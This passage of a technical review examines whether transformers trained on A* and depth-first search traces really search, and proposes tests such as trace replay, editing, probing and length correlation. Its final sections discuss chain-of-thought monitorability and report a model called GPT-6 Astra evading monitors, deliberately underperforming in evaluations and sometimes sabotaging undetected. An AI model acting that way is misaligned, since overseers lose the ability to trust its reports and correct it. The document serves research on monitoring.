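
After GRPO, the model with links did better on every task and needed fewer expansions. Kang and colleagues suggest that the links help the model keep track of the search and backtrack more effectively. Based on their analysis of failures, the benefit may be simpler: links help the model write the correct plan once the search has found a route to the goal. They counted the failures in which the search had found a route but the model then wrote the wrong plan. If these cases are added to the successes, the search after GRPO worked on 96.0% of Sokoban problems without links and 94.3% with them. On the grid, the figures were 99.7% and 100%.

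So the higher success rate comes almost entirely from reading the plan out of the trace. The comparison slightly favours the format without links, because Kang and colleagues counted a search as successful if any path to the goal could be assembled from the states it visited. It still suggests that the missing links alone could explain the mismatches between trace and plan in the A* models.

Kang and colleagues also trained the same language model to score moves for an external best-first search, which computes every new state exactly. The model with links solved about as many problems as that system on Blocks World and the grid, and needed fewer expansions (7.3 against 8.6 on Blocks World, and 14.3 against 17.0 on the grid). It fell short only in Sokoban, where the external search solved 99.1% of the puzzles with 64.1 expansions on average. The model with links solved 98.9% with 54.7 expansions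 when a program prevented it from writing illegal moves. Much of its remaining weakness in Sokoban therefore came from errors in carrying out moves rather than from poor choices of move.

GRPO cut the average length of the Sokoban searches by 28% in the format with links. Because invalid traces earned no reward, this is better evidence of a more efficient search than Searchformer's shorter traces are. The success rate also rose, so the model didn't shorten its searches by giving up on hard puzzles. The saved expansions must come from branches that the model no longer writes out, either because it has learned to recognise them as unpromising or because it explores part of them internally.

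## Is the search done in the written tokens or inside the network?

A trace doesn't show how the search chooses its next state, so a trace-trained model has to make at least that choice inside the network. It may do far more there, perhaps even finding the whole plan before it writes the first row.

### Choosing the next cell to close

Suppose a model has just written a `create` row for the last free neighbour of a cell. It must now pick the frontier cell with the lowest f-value, breaking ties as A* does. It next writes `close`, then the cell's x-coordinate, then its y-coordinate, each in a separate forward pass. The pass that writes x must already have selected a cell, and the pass that writes y must select the same one.

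The f-values are easy to compute. The last token of a `create` row comes right after g, so an attention head (one of the attention operations a layer runs in parallel) can copy g, and the network can add it to h.

Finding the frontier is harder, because each token in the trace can attend only to earlier tokens. Row 3 of the nine-row trace in the first section creates (0,1). When the model processes that row, the row that closes (0,1) doesn't exist yet, so nothing the network computes there can show whether the cell is still open later on. A later token has to combine the two kinds of row. For example, it could collect a score for every cell n:

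score(n) = (M − f(n)) · (number of `create` rows for n) − M · (number of `close` rows for n),

where M is larger than any f-value. If the search creates each cell only once, a frontier cell scores M − f, which is positive. A closed cell scores −f, and a cell that the search hasn't reached scores zero. The highest score therefore belongs to the frontier cell with the lowest f-value. After row 6 of the nine-row trace, with M = 10, the two closed cells score −3, while (0,0) and (1,1) both score 7. A small bonus for the older row would settle the tie.

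Attention computes averages, not sums, so with n rows the scores shrink by a factor of n. Two cells whose f-values differ by 2 end up 0.2 apart after 10 rows but less than 0.01 apart after 300. Small inaccuracies could then change which cell is chosen, which may be one reason each token is harder to get right in larger mazes. A trained network might do the whole calculation differently.

### Three layers or twelve

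The theoretical part of *Transformers in the Dark* builds a similar calculation into explicit weights. Its greedy strategy picks an unvisited node whose parent has the highest estimated value. The trace lists each visited node, its value and its children. Suppose the search has visited the root a (value 0.4, children b and c) and then b (value 0.7, children d and e). The network scores every mention of a node and adds up the scores:

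| Node | Score as a listed child | Score as a visited node | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | −1 | −1 |
| b | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 |
| c | 0.4 | none | 0.4 |
| d | 0.7 | none | 0.7 |
| e | 0.7 | none | 0.7 |

This takes three layers. The first marks each mention as a visited node or a listed child, the second assigns the scores, and the third combines them. The network then picks d or e at random. If all the values are equal, the network, with the same weights, picks uniformly from the frontier.

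Strategies that walk down from the root at every step, including UCT, take twelve layers. For UCT, ten of these layers choose a branch by totaling the rewards and visits from the whole trace, linking each child to its parent, gathering the children at the current fork and scoring them. The other two start each walk at the root and check whether it has reached a new node.

For these strategies, the model writes out the whole path from the root to the chosen node, so each forward pass only has to choose one branch. This makes the trace longer: it can grow with the square of the number of search steps, while the simpler format grows linearly. The vectors also have to be wide enough to hold an entry for every node. With T steps and B children per node, they need 10 + TB numbers in the three-layer network and 26 + 7TB in the twelve-layer one, or 110 and 726 for 50 steps in a binary tree.

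As *Transformers in the Dark* points out, these proofs show what a transformer can do, not what it learns through training. They also assume idealised attention, which avoids the problem of small differences described above. The paper's trained transformers received a list of the frontier at each step, so their success doesn't show that a transformer can learn the part of the construction that identifies the frontier.

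### An easier rule that works until a dead end

A network can often imitate A* on these grids without finding a minimum, because each move either leaves f unchanged or raises it by 2. The f-values of the cells A* closes never decrease, so if a frontier cell has the same f-value as the cell A* has just closed, no other frontier cell has a lower one. Closing that cell next is correct unless the tie-breaking rule picks another cell.

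So a model could copy the current f-value and look for a match among the cells it created most recently. While the search is heading towards the goal, there will usually be one. The rule breaks down when the path runs into a wall, as in this maze:

```
y=3    #    .    .    .
y=2    S    .    #    .
y=1    .    #    #    .
y=0    .    .    .    G
      x=0  x=1  x=2  x=3
```

| Row | Tokens | f |
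|---|---|---|
| 1 | `create 0 2 c0 c5` | 5 |
| 2 | `close 0 2 c0 c5` | 5 |
| 3 | `create 0 1 c1 c4` | 5 |
| 4 | `create 1 2 c1 c4` | 5 |
| 5 | `close 1 2 c1 c4` | 5 |
| 6 | `create 1 3 c2 c5` | 7 |

A* now has to go back to (0,1), listed in row 3, because its f-value is still 5. A model that considers only the cells created since the last `close` row finds only (1,3) and closes that instead. It then goes round the top of the maze and finds a plan of seven moves, while A* finds one of five. Looking back a few more rows would be enough here, but in a large maze the right cell may be hundreds of rows back. Also, when there is no match nearby, the model has to check the whole frontier to tell whether to look further back or move on to the next f-value.

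Valmeekam and colleagues' 2026 checker would accept this faulty trace. However, 95% of one model's correct plans for Wilson mazes had valid traces under their stricter 2025 list of errors. Those mazes are full of dead ends, so that model probably doesn't rely only on recent rows. It could still use a long-range version of the shortcut, checking the whole frontier for a cell with the current f-value instead of comparing all the f-values.

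### Depth-first search from two attention heads

Depth-first search doesn't compare costs, so at each step the network only has to find an unvisited child of the current node or, if there is none, the node's parent. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) shows how two layers can do this. The prompt lists the edges of a directed graph, and the trace lists the nodes in the order the search visits them, including returns to parent nodes.

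In the first layer, each token copies the one before it, so every edge's target token also holds the edge's source, and every node in the trace also holds the node the search came from. In the second layer, a "forward" head adds the children of the current node and subtracts every node already in the trace. A "backtracking" head adds the nodes the search came from when it entered the current node and subtracts the nodes it went to when it left.

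Suppose node 1 has the parent 0 and the children 2, 3 and 4, and the trace so far is 0, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1. The heads then give these scores:

| Node | Forward head | Backtracking head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 − 1 = 0 | +1 − 1 = 0 |
| 3 | +1 − 1 = 0 | +1 − 1 = 0 |
| 4 | +1 | 0 |

The network sets negative scores to zero and gives the forward head more weight, so it moves to node 4. Once it has visited 4 and returned, the forward head gives no more candidates and the search goes back to 0. The network doesn't need to store a stack of unfinished nodes, because it can compute the parent from the trace each time. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) also gives a construction with two layers and two heads, in which the number of written steps grows in proportion to the number of nodes plus edges.

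One layer isn't enough unless it is very large. Ma and Sojoudi prove that on dense graphs with N nodes, the number of heads times the vector width times the bits of precision must grow at least as fast as N². With two layers, N log N is enough.

Real attention retrieves each item with some error. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, a model had to recognise when a search had visited all k children of a node. Its accuracy fell roughly as rᵏ, where r is the accuracy for one child. If r is 99%, rᵏ is about 96% for four children and 53% for 64.

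More layers would let a model do part of the search internally while still writing a depth-first trace. Ma and Sojoudi construct networks with k ≥ 3 layers that check before each move whether a child is within 2^(k−3) steps of the goal, which is 32 steps for eight layers. The trace would be a legal depth-first search with surprisingly good choices, but it wouldn't show how the network made them. This construction lets tokens attend in both directions, unlike the decoders that write most search traces.

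Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find the two-layer mechanism, though they built in much of it beforehand. They fixed the first layer and what the heads write, and trained only the matrices that determine where the second layer's heads attend. The training examples all use one graph with its labels shuffled, in which the search visits a node's children one by one and returns after each. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the model eventually chose correctly in all 64,325 test states, which came from 300 random graphs.

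Other learning results cover trees, where only one path connects any two nodes. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a one-layer network that finds such paths by writing them out. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a two-head network for random depth-first search, with weights chosen to resemble those that training produces.

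### What networks learn without traces

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers that had to do the whole search internally. Each problem lists the edges of a directed acyclic graph in random order, along with a start node and a goal node. In a single forward pass, the model has to name the next node on a path to the goal.

The training graphs made a large difference. In ordinary random graphs, the model usually has to look only one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on these did badly when it had to look five steps ahead. Saparov and colleagues therefore generated graphs in which all search distances were equally common and simple rules of thumb didn't help. After training on 883 million examples, a six-layer model was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes.

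To find out how the model worked, the researchers changed individual attention weights and recorded which changes affected its prediction. They also altered nodes and positions in the input to see what information each important attention operation depended on. They then linked these operations to reconstruct the model's computation for 2,000 problems.

They found the same algorithm for nearly all of them. Each node's token holds a set of nodes that can be reached from that node (or that can reach it). If the set for node 1 contains 3 and the set for node 3 contains 5, the next layer can add 5 to the set for node 1. Merging two sets can double the distance they cover, so the reach can grow exponentially with the number of layers. The same analysis didn't find the algorithm in an untrained network.

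The trained model didn't always merge the largest sets available. This would explain why a model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 steps could also handle 13 and 14 steps, but no more.

This is still a search, although it has no frontier and never backtracks. It works on all the nodes at once, so a researcher who looked only for the parts of A* or depth-first search could easily conclude that the network wasn't searching.

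*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a different method in a six-layer model that writes the path from the root of a 16-node tree to one of its leaves. The model solved 99.7% of new trees. Its first layer joins the two nodes of each edge, much as in Ma and Sojoudi's construction. Each later layer climbs one edge from the goal towards the root, so the model can cover five edges in a forward pass.

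For longer paths, the transformer also climbs the tree from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at the positions of tokens that are no longer needed, such as commas, and joins them to the path from the goal. If that fails, it uses a rule of thumb and favours children that aren't leaves, since a leaf other than the goal is a dead end.

Brinkmann and colleagues supported this with interventions. They swapped the output of an attention head between trees that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head carries that node, the swap should not affect performance, and performance did stay close to normal for paths of up to five edges. When they replaced the partial paths held at other tokens, predictions barely changed for paths of up to five edges but got worse for longer ones. They analysed only trees whose edges appeared in a particular order in the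 prompt, although preliminary checks suggested similar mechanisms for other orders.

### Easier to represent, still hard to learn

Saparov and colleagues' method didn't scale well. They trained eight-layer models from 14 random starts for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models didn't consistently need less training. The researchers conclude that making transformers bigger won't be enough to make them search robustly.

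That conclusion doesn't seem to hold for mazes. Nolte and colleagues' 8M-parameter model finds paths in 30×30 mazes, which have hundreds of free cells, without writing a trace. Mazes may be easier because a cell's possible neighbours are the same in every maze, so a network can learn them once, whereas the connections in Saparov and colleagues' graphs change with every problem. Nolte and colleagues also used a different training objective.

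Saparov and colleagues then tested whether written steps help. In one experiment, the model was given the graph and the nodes that a depth-first search had visited so far, and had to predict the next one. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, but the model still had more difficulty as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall.

In another experiment, a four-layer model had to choose a visited node with an unvisited child, then name one of that node's unvisited children. This task resembles choosing from a search frontier. It was again harder to learn on larger graphs, and increasing the model's size didn't help on graphs of up to 45 nodes.

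Writing out the search therefore reduces the number of layers the network needs, but training can still fail to find working weights for such a shallow network. These experiments always gave the model a correct history, so they don't measure the errors that build up when a model continues its own trace.

### Inside models trained on traces

There is much less direct evidence about models trained on search traces. We know of no study that looks inside a model trained on A*, breadth-first or depth-first traces for a representation of the frontier or the f-values. The closest work we know of is *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, which mainly tests behaviour.

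Its main task is 3-SAT, in which a solver must set 50 true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions. Conventional software makes the logical deductions and writes out the current state at each step. The transformer, trained on 5,000 solver traces, decides whether to set another variable or backtrack. The correct decision depends only on the current state.

In 28,420 pairs of cases with the same state but different histories, the model's most likely action was the same in only 71% of pairs. In a graph-colouring task, the figure was 89%. The model evidently uses the earlier text for more than working out the current state, which its input already contains.

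When the researchers removed the earlier steps and left only the problem and the current state, the model's success rate fell from 16.5% to 4.8%, although the 16.5% figure varied widely between training runs. They also trained a model on the same traces while blocking attention to earlier steps. Given the same limited input, it solved 93.4% of the problems. So a transformer can learn the right rule from these traces, but ordinary next-token training led to a different one.

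A* traces don't restate the frontier, so a model has to read earlier rows to follow the algorithm. But the 3-SAT result shows that a model can depend heavily on its history without using it the way the algorithm does.

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) examines the goal check in a model that solves Countdown by writing out its reasoning. When the model reaches the right answer, 33 of its 576 attention heads direct at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt. Disabling such heads can stop the model from recognising its correct answer. This is causal evidence for one component of search, but it doesn't show how the model chooses the next state or keeps track of unexplored ones.

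It remains unclear whether the A* models choose the next cell by comparing f-values or by matching the current one. It is also unclear whether they take the plan from the trace or find it separately, as the models trained on swapped traces must.

Searchformer's encoder could in principle merge reachable sets, as Saparov and colleagues' models do. Since the prompt doesn't list the free cells, the encoder would have to store those cells' reachable sets at other tokens, much as Brinkmann and colleagues' model stores information at commas. Alternatively, the decoder could use the rows of the trace as working space, as the swapped-trace models might. The search for the plan would then happen inside the network but still depend on the written rows.

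## Which tests can detect a learned search?

A test for search inside a neural network is hard to judge when nobody knows whether the network searches. Models trained on search traces make this easier because an experimenter can compute what A* should do next, even after a history that no model generated.

The swapped-trace models are useful negative examples because they write out a search of a different maze from the one in the prompt. A detector that identifies this as a search of the prompt's maze has produced a false positive. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) similarly tests its detector on random processes with rules set by the experimenter, using an untrained transformer for comparison.

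### Replaying the trace

Replaying a trace with a checker is the simplest of the five tests. A trace that passes is a legal search of the given maze under the checker's rules, but the model may not have used it to find the plan. The swapped-trace models fail every time, as expected.

A fail is harder to interpret, because one slip in a sound search is enough to cause it. But as an earlier section showed, accumulated slips alone do not explain Valmeekam and colleagues' results on longer searches. The training searches had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, and the two longer sets had 3,500 to 4,000 and 4,000 to 4,500. At a constant error rate per token, the model should have got both trace and plan right on about 41% and 37% of the longer sets, but it did so on only 21.6% and 8.4%. For accumulated slips to explain those scores, the searches would have to be about three and nearly five times as long as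 the ones in the training range.

So accumulated slips can't explain the whole decline. On searches of under 1,000 tokens, the model also got only 67.9% right, when it should have got at least 79% if accumulated slips were the only cause. Errors unrelated to length, such as misreading the plan from a correct trace, could explain some of that gap. But the model's error rate, unlike A*'s, clearly depends on how close a search is to the training lengths.

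### Editing the trace midway

Replay covers only the histories that a model writes on its own. An experimenter can test whether the model's next step depends on a particular row by changing that row and letting the model continue. The 4×4 maze from the previous section, with its start at (0,2) and goal at (3,0), can serve as an example.

After six rows, A* has closed (0,2) and (1,2). The frontier holds (0,1), with f = 1 + 4 = 5, and (1,3), with f = 2 + 5 = 7, so A* closes (0,1) next. Changing row 6 from `create 1 3 c2 c5` to `create 1 3 c2 c1` lowers the f-value of (1,3) to 3, so a model that compares the written f-values should close (1,3) instead.

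The experimenter runs the edited text through the network from the beginning, adds the token `close`, and reads the predicted next token, an x-coordinate. A 0 means (0,1) and a 1 means (1,3). The table gives the predictions for four rules a model might follow, with two further edits as controls.

| Edit | f of (0,1) | f of (1,3) | Lowest written f | Same f as the last closed cell, else the next higher | Only cells created since the last `close` | Ignores written costs |
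|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 6 becomes `create 1 3 c2 c1` | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 becomes `create 0 1 c5 c4` | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 6 becomes `create 1 3 c4 c5` | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the first edit separates a real comparison of f-values from the equal-f shortcut. The last edit shouldn't change anything, so if it does, the model is probably reacting to the unusual number rather than the order of the f-values.

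Passing all four rows would be strong evidence about how the model chooses its next state. Failing would be weaker evidence, for two reasons. First, the model might recompute h from the coordinates and ignore the false value in row 6, which would give the same answers as the equal-f shortcut. Second, the first edit creates text that no A* run could produce, since f never falls along a path in these mazes, so a model that searches properly on normal traces might still handle this one badly.

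A milder edit leaves a history that A* could have produced. In the 3×3 maze from the first section, A* can close either (0,0) or (1,1) at row 7. Changing `close 0 0` to `close 1 1` gives a history that a model trained with random tie-breaking could have seen in training. The model should then create (2,1), which it would otherwise have left out, and close (0,0) or the goal before closing (2,1). This edit can't distinguish the four rules as clearly, but a failure is much harder to blame on unfamiliar input.

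How much we can conclude from a passed test also depends on the format of the trace. The breadth-first traces in the tree experiments of *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* include the queue itself, so a model can read the next node from the most recent entry. A model that copied that entry would respond correctly to any edit of the queue without having learned to build one.

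Swapped-trace models would probably pass the edit test. They learned from correct A* runs of other mazes, so the simplest way to predict the next row is still to follow the f-values in the rows above. A pass therefore shows that the model continues a search by the right rule, but the maze it searches may not exist. We know of no study that has run this test on a trace-trained model.

### Altering the trace to see whether the answer follows

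The same kind of intervention can show whether the plan depends on the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) suggests changing a large language model's reasoning text and measuring how often its answer changes. If the answer rarely changes, it may depend little on the text.

In a maze, an experimenter can test whether the model uses the content of a trace by predicting which answer should follow from it. A changed answer alone isn't enough, since damaged text could confuse the model. In the 3×3 maze, a trace that closes only (0,0) on the way to the goal supports one of the two shortest plans, and a trace that closes only (1,1) supports the other. Both traces are legal and both plans are correct, so the walls don't favor either. If the model's plan matches whichever trace it is given, across many such mazes, it is reading the plan from the trace. If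 it writes the same plan both times, the plan comes from somewhere else.

Two models at opposite extremes provide clear reference cases for this test. A swapped-trace model should write the same plan whatever the trace. In the maze network of Yang and colleagues, the action depends only on the last step of the simulated search, so some changes to that step must change the action. If the test can't distinguish these two models, it isn't worth applying to Searchformer.

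A failure on small mazes may not carry over to large ones. A model might find a short path without the trace but need the trace for a long one, so the experimenter should compare maze sizes. It would also help to know when in the trace the plan becomes available. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, stop a language model's reasoning at 20 evenly spaced points, force an answer at each, and find the earliest point after which the most likely answer no longer changes. The same test on a maze would insert the `plan` token before the search reaches the goal. A correct plan at that point can't have come from the finished trace. A wrong plan would mean little in most of these models, because they were never trained on plans that follow a partial trace. Dualformer, which was trained on traces with rows deleted, would be a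 better candidate.

### Comparing trace length with difficulty

A* produces longer traces on harder mazes, so a model that follows A* should do the same. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by comparing the length of each generated trace with that of A*'s trace for the same maze. They report both Pearson's and Spearman's correlations. Pearson's measures how closely the pairs of lengths fit a straight line. Spearman's does the same for the ranks of the lengths, so it measures only whether longer A* traces go with longer generated ones.

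| Model | Test mazes | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson-trained | All five types | 0.008 | 0.413 |
| Wilson-trained | Wilson | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Wilson-trained | Searchformer-style | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Searchformer-style | All five types | 0.197 | 0.509 |

They conclude that trace length is largely unrelated to problem difficulty, and that the agreement on Wilson mazes may be an artifact of the training distribution.

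The gap between the two measures needs explaining first. Valmeekam and colleagues mention that many responses run on to the limit of 32,000 tokens without a valid solution. Such a response is an enormous outlier when a normal trace has a couple of thousand tokens. Suppose a model matches A*'s length exactly except on a random share q of mazes, where it runs to the limit L. If A*'s traces have mean length μ and standard deviation σ, then

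Pearson = √(1 − q) · σ / √(σ² + q(L − μ)²),

Spearman = (1 − q)² / √(1 − q³).

With μ = 2,000 and σ = 1,000, values chosen for illustration, the results are:

| Share of runs at the limit | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5% | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| 36% | 0.04 | 0.42 |

On Wilson mazes, the reported correlation between trace length and difficulty is 0.40 by Pearson's measure and 0.98 by Spearman's. Fewer than ten runaway responses in a thousand could produce this gap, even if every other trace had exactly the right length. The Pearson correlation therefore reflects a handful of failures more than the rest of the responses. Spearman's is the better guide, and it shows that length follows difficulty very closely on new mazes of the familiar type.

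The last row of the table may also explain the pooled result. About 36% of the Wilson-trained model's responses contain a malformed row, and a response that the limit cuts off mid-row would presumably count as malformed. If most of those responses are runaways, a model that otherwise tracked A* perfectly would score about what Valmeekam and colleagues report for all five types. The match is only rough, since the runaways are probably concentrated in the cave-like mazes.

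The general conclusion is therefore too strong, but the relation does disappear on Searchformer-style mazes. The rank correlation there is also 0.02, which a few outliers couldn't produce. Nearly all the responses would have to hit the limit, but the published description is of lengths that fluctuate. However, the model solves none of these mazes, so the length test adds little to what its accuracy already shows. Separate correlations for Kruskal and depth-first mazes would be more informative, since the model never trained on them but solves 83.2% and 54.0% of them, respectively, nearly always with valid traces.

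Palod and colleagues, in *Performative Thinking?*, also gave a Wilson-trained model 100 grids with no walls. It solved 5, and on some of the easiest it wrote until it reached the 32,000-token limit. They argue that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it needs. An empty grid isn't always easy for A*, because every cell in the rectangle between start and goal has the same f-value. If that rectangle measures 16 by 16, A* may close anything from a few dozen cells to all 256, depending on how it breaks ties. Even closing all 256 would take far fewer than 32,000 tokens to write out.

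These grids may be unfamiliar simply because their prompts list a different number of walls. In a grid of 900 squares, a Wilson maze always has 225 cells and 224 passages joining them, which leaves 451 walls. The prompt lists the walls, so the model trained only on prompts with 451 of them. Kruskal and depth-first mazes also have 451, and the model handles those. Searchformer-style mazes have 270 to 450, and an empty grid has none. Su and colleagues suspected prompt length when Dualformer failed on mazes with few walls, and it could be the cause here too. Training on loop-free mazes of several sizes would test this, because the prompt length would vary.

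*Don't Overthink it* (2025) found that large language models reason longer on harder questions on average, although for any one question the shorter attempts tend to be better. Hard questions may also be less like the training data, so this finding doesn't show whether difficulty or unfamiliarity causes the longer reasoning.

Even a perfect correlation between trace length and the number of operations in a problem would be weak evidence of search. When Puduppully and colleagues matched swapped traces to each problem's number of operations, the training data gave the model a strong signal of how long its trace should be, yet none of the traces it produced were valid. Such a model could pass a length test by producing invalid traces of the right length.

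### Reading the frontier from hidden states and changing it

The remaining test is to look for the frontier in the vectors the network computes. The usual tool is a probe, a simple model trained to predict something from those vectors, such as whether a given cell is on the frontier. High accuracy can be misleading. If 15 of a maze's 900 cells are on the frontier, a probe that always answers "no" is right 98.3% of the time. A better baseline is a probe on an untrained network, whose vectors already contain some information about the input.

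Next, the experimenter changes what the probe found and sees whether the model's behaviour changes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows how to do this for a closely related structure. To continue a sequence of nested brackets correctly, a network has to know which brackets are still open, much as a depth-first search has to know which states it must return to. The study trains probes for the nesting depth and for the innermost open bracket. It then removes the probed directions from a hidden vector h,

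h′ = h − αP h,

where P projects onto those directions and α = 1 removes them completely. As a control, it removes the same number of random directions. If the random removal does as much damage, the probed directions weren't special.

For an A* model, removal alone would be too crude a test, since a broken model can fail in many ways. A more specific test in the 4×4 maze would be to alter the vectors so that (0,1) reads as closed, leave the text unchanged, and check whether the model now closes (1,3). The experimenter could then let the model finish and check whether the plan changes too. If both changed, this would be the most direct evidence of a learned search that these tests could provide, because it would link an internal frontier to the choice of state and to the answer.

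The swapped-trace models again show why both steps matter. They may well track a frontier, since they have to write plausible A* rows, but it would be the frontier of the imaginary maze in the trace. Changing that frontier should alter the next row but not the plan.

A network that fails this test may still be searching. It might store the frontier in a form that a simple probe can't read, or spread it over many tokens. It might also recompute the frontier from the written rows at each choice, in which case the test would need to change the attention to those rows instead. A network that merges sets of reachable cells, as in the previous section, would also fail.

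### The dispute over reasoning text

These tests are relevant to a wider debate about large language models, which write a "chain of thought" in ordinary language before they answer. Developers use automated monitors to check this text for signs of misbehaviour, but the monitors are useful only if the text reveals what the model is doing.

Kambhampati and colleagues think people read far too much into intermediate tokens. They say that treating these tokens as thoughts is wishful, creates false confidence and sends researchers in unproductive directions. One of their examples is the "aha moment" that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 celebrated. They argue that something has changed in a person's mind when the person says "aha", whereas when a model writes it, the next forward pass differs from the last only by one more token in the context. That argument proves less than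 it seems to, because a single `close` row is also just a few more tokens, yet can determine the rest of a search. Their stronger evidence is that fluent, well-formed traces can be wrong or irrelevant while the answers are right. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that relying on such text for safety monitoring in critical settings is unwise, and recommend independent checks on the model's answers and decisions.

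Korbak and colleagues, a group of more than 40 researchers from AI companies, government institutes and universities, accept that the text is incomplete but consider it too useful to give up. They give two reasons why a monitor can work. First, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, which helps but may not last. Second, on hard enough tasks they must write it out, because a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written tokens. If serious misbehaviour takes that much planning, some of the planning must appear in the text. They add that models trained on human language will by default use words in their usual sense. But they stress that neither of the two reasons guarantees that the incriminating part will be visible.

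The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether the text is a valid derivation of the answer, while a monitor only needs evidence of what the model intends to do. If a model writes "let's hack" and then makes an arithmetic error, a monitor can still detect the intent to hack. The maze experiments with swapped traces are also a poor counterexample to the argument from necessity, since those models can evidently find a path without a meaningful trace.

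The iGSM arithmetic problems are a fairer test. On problems with 23 operations, a solution-only model does about as well as always guessing zero, so the written steps are needed. Yet nearly a third of the correct answers come with invalid traces. Puduppully and colleagues attribute this to the problems being harder than those in training, not to any incentive for concealment. They also warn that the network may have done useful reasoning internally even when its trace is invalid.

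Bürger and colleagues tested necessity directly in language models of up to 31 billion parameters. In one task, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 had to choose between ten thyroid conditions on the basis of 22 facts about a patient. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without it. To measure the influence of one fact, they removed it from the prompt and compared the success rates:

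R = (success with the fact − success without it) / success with the fact.

If the rates are 50% and 40%, at least 20% of the correct answers must have depended on the fact. For the patient's sex, the average was at least 19%, and for the clinical attribute "query on thyroxine" it was at least 24%. The reasoning text almost never mentioned either as a reason.

The fact might have influenced the answer only at the end, after the necessary reasoning was done. To test this, Bürger and colleagues kept the reasoning from a prompt without the fact and inserted the fact just before the answer. That produced only about 7% and 14% of the full effect, so most of the influence passed through the reasoning, even though it wasn't visible in the text. The method can't show which individual answers were affected, and the tasks were harmless. Bürger and colleagues also think that monitoring should work when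 the behaviour takes many consecutive steps of its own. They note that an earlier study by Emmons and colleagues, which probably met that condition, found almost perfect monitoring. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise describes current models as typically monitorable where the reasoning is necessary, with no guarantee that this will last.

It may already be changing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking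 text, and takes this to mean that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning, which is roughly what the argument from necessity predicts.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall. But Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, reports a decline on OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations. OpenAI still uses monitoring as one layer of protection and calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

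The range of tasks that require written reasoning could also shrink. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that Astra can solve complex reasoning tasks without any chain of thought. Looped models run the same layers several times for each token, so they can do more steps in sequence before they have to write anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026) describes experts who worry less about Astra's loops than about other companies taking the technique further. Training can also weaken monitoring. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studies how badly specified rewards do this and lists other causes, including training against a monitor and accidentally letting the reasoning influence the grade.

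Necessity should therefore be measured for each model and each kind of behaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats it as one of five linked conditions and proposes that developers report an indicator for each.

### From mazes to ordinary language

Results from small models can't settle this dispute, because several of the tests don't carry over to large models that reason in English. No program can replay a page of English and find the first illegal step, so a reader or another language model has to decide what each sentence means and whether it follows. An edited sentence also has no single correct continuation. A model trained on many texts in which people correct themselves may repair the edit, whereas a maze model trained only on correct traces had no examples of correction in its training data.

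The tokens also get their meaning differently. In a network trained from random weights, `close` means whatever the maze data make it useful for. A large model learned the word "because" from a vast amount of human writing before it was rewarded for correct answers, so there is reason to expect it to use the word in the ordinary way. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B fits this, since it wrote a valid trace with every correct plan on loop-free mazes, but that is a single preliminary experiment with an equally fixed format.

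The maze models' invalid traces come from imperfect learning or from a reward that doesn't depend on the trace, so studying them gives researchers no practice at catching a model that writes misleading text on purpose.

Altering the text and changing the hidden states transfer best to large models, because neither requires a formal grammar. Researchers can already alter a large model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match, but they can rarely say in advance what the new answer should be. Changing hidden states requires some idea of what to look for, and nobody knows what a large model would store in place of a frontier. Researchers shouldn't trust a method on a large model if it classifies a swapped trace as a real search. Even a method that gives correct results on the mazes would still need testing on language tasks where the experimenter has planted the correct procedure.
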